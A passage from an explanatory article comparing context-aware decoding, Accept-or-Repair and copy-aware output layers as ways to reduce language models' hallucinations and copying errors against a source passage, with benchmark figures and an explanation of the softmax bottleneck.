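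Tao and Agrawal choose between the two predictions. Their method keeps the prediction made without the passage when the two roughly agree and that one is confident. Otherwise, it uses the prediction made with the passage if that one is confident. It needed the contrast formula for only 1% to 2% of tokens. The method beat ordinary context-aware decoding in their tests, but Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) later found in *Accept or Repair* that it helped little on average across six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. AdaCAD is a variant of context-aware decoding that adjusts α according to how much the two predictions differ.

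| Method | Score on altered passages | Score on ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding | 60.6 | 74.8 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 |

Accept-or-Repair, the paper's own method, first samples an ordinary answer and keeps it if the same words appear in the passage. Otherwise it generates up to two replacements with contrastive decoding, and rejects any that repeat the model's answer from memory when the passage supports a different one. On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding turned 12.2% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, while Accept-or-Repair did this to four out of 24,639.

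A simple word check thus did more to reduce hallucination than making the model favour the source more strongly. The check suits short answers best, and it would flag "Zac Goldwin" for correction. But it would accept a sentence that named Sadiq Khan as the Conservative winner, because his name is in the article.

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) points out that all the contrastive methods assume the source is more trustworthy than the model's memory. When Tao and Agrawal gave Llama-3.1-8B passages with related but misleading details, its accuracy on 100 questions fell from 50% to 29% even with ordinary decoding. GPT-5.2 also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without such passages.

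### Where current models still miscopy

Language models still make mistakes in exact copying, even when nothing they have memorized competes with the source. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) tested models on contracts, scientific papers, code and random strings, and found that they often depart from the original partway through or fail to stop at the right place. Adding a component that decides when to copy, how far to copy and when to stop raised exact matches by 35% in relative terms, without changing the three models it was attached to.

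According to *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), leading models that can accurately copy random strings fail on repetitive ones. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes stopped too early and sometimes returned nothing.

These tests don't count miscopied names, and errors on long strings are a poor predictor of them. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that small slips add up over thousands of tokens. A model that copies each token correctly 99.99% of the time would copy 10,000 tokens without a mistake only 37% of the time, but it would copy a three-token surname correctly 99.97% of the time. Errors like "Goldwin" could therefore be very rare in a model that still fails at long transcriptions.

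### Changing the decoding or changing the output layer

Context-aware decoding estimates what the model would have produced from memory alone by running it without the source. A copy-aware output layer lacks this estimate because it receives only hidden states in which memory and source are already mixed. Users can also change α for each request, setting it high for a contract they trust and to zero for a doubtful web page.

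But context-aware decoding can't get around the softmax bottleneck. Both sets of logits use the same token embeddings, so

(1 + α)(h_with · w_v) − α(h_without · w_v) = [(1 + α)h_with − αh_without] · w_v

A single hidden state would give the same result. If the embeddings of "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" form an exact parallelogram, "king" and "woman" still can't both have probabilities above 25%, whatever the value of α. Preference training, as in CopyPasteLLM, also keeps the ordinary output layer, so the same limit applies unless training changes the embeddings.

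*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) does escape it, by adding a bonus to the logits of tokens that the source supports. If all four words start at 25% and "king" and "woman" each get a bonus of 2, they rise to 44% each. The method resembles a context partition but needs no training. Unlike the bonus, which only raises scores, a trained partition can also learn to lower the scores of context words, as in the list of racket sports.

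The methods also differ in how much computation they add. Context-aware decoding processed 18% more tokens than plain sampling in Lee and colleagues' tests, where the answers were short. For a long text written from a short source, the figure would approach 100%, because the model has to make two predictions for every token. Godey and Artzi's Copy-Paste head adds only a few percent, and models trained with it learn when to use it, copying more as the context gets longer. But developers may need to include the head from the start of training, while anyone with access to a finished model's logits can try context-aware decoding immediately.
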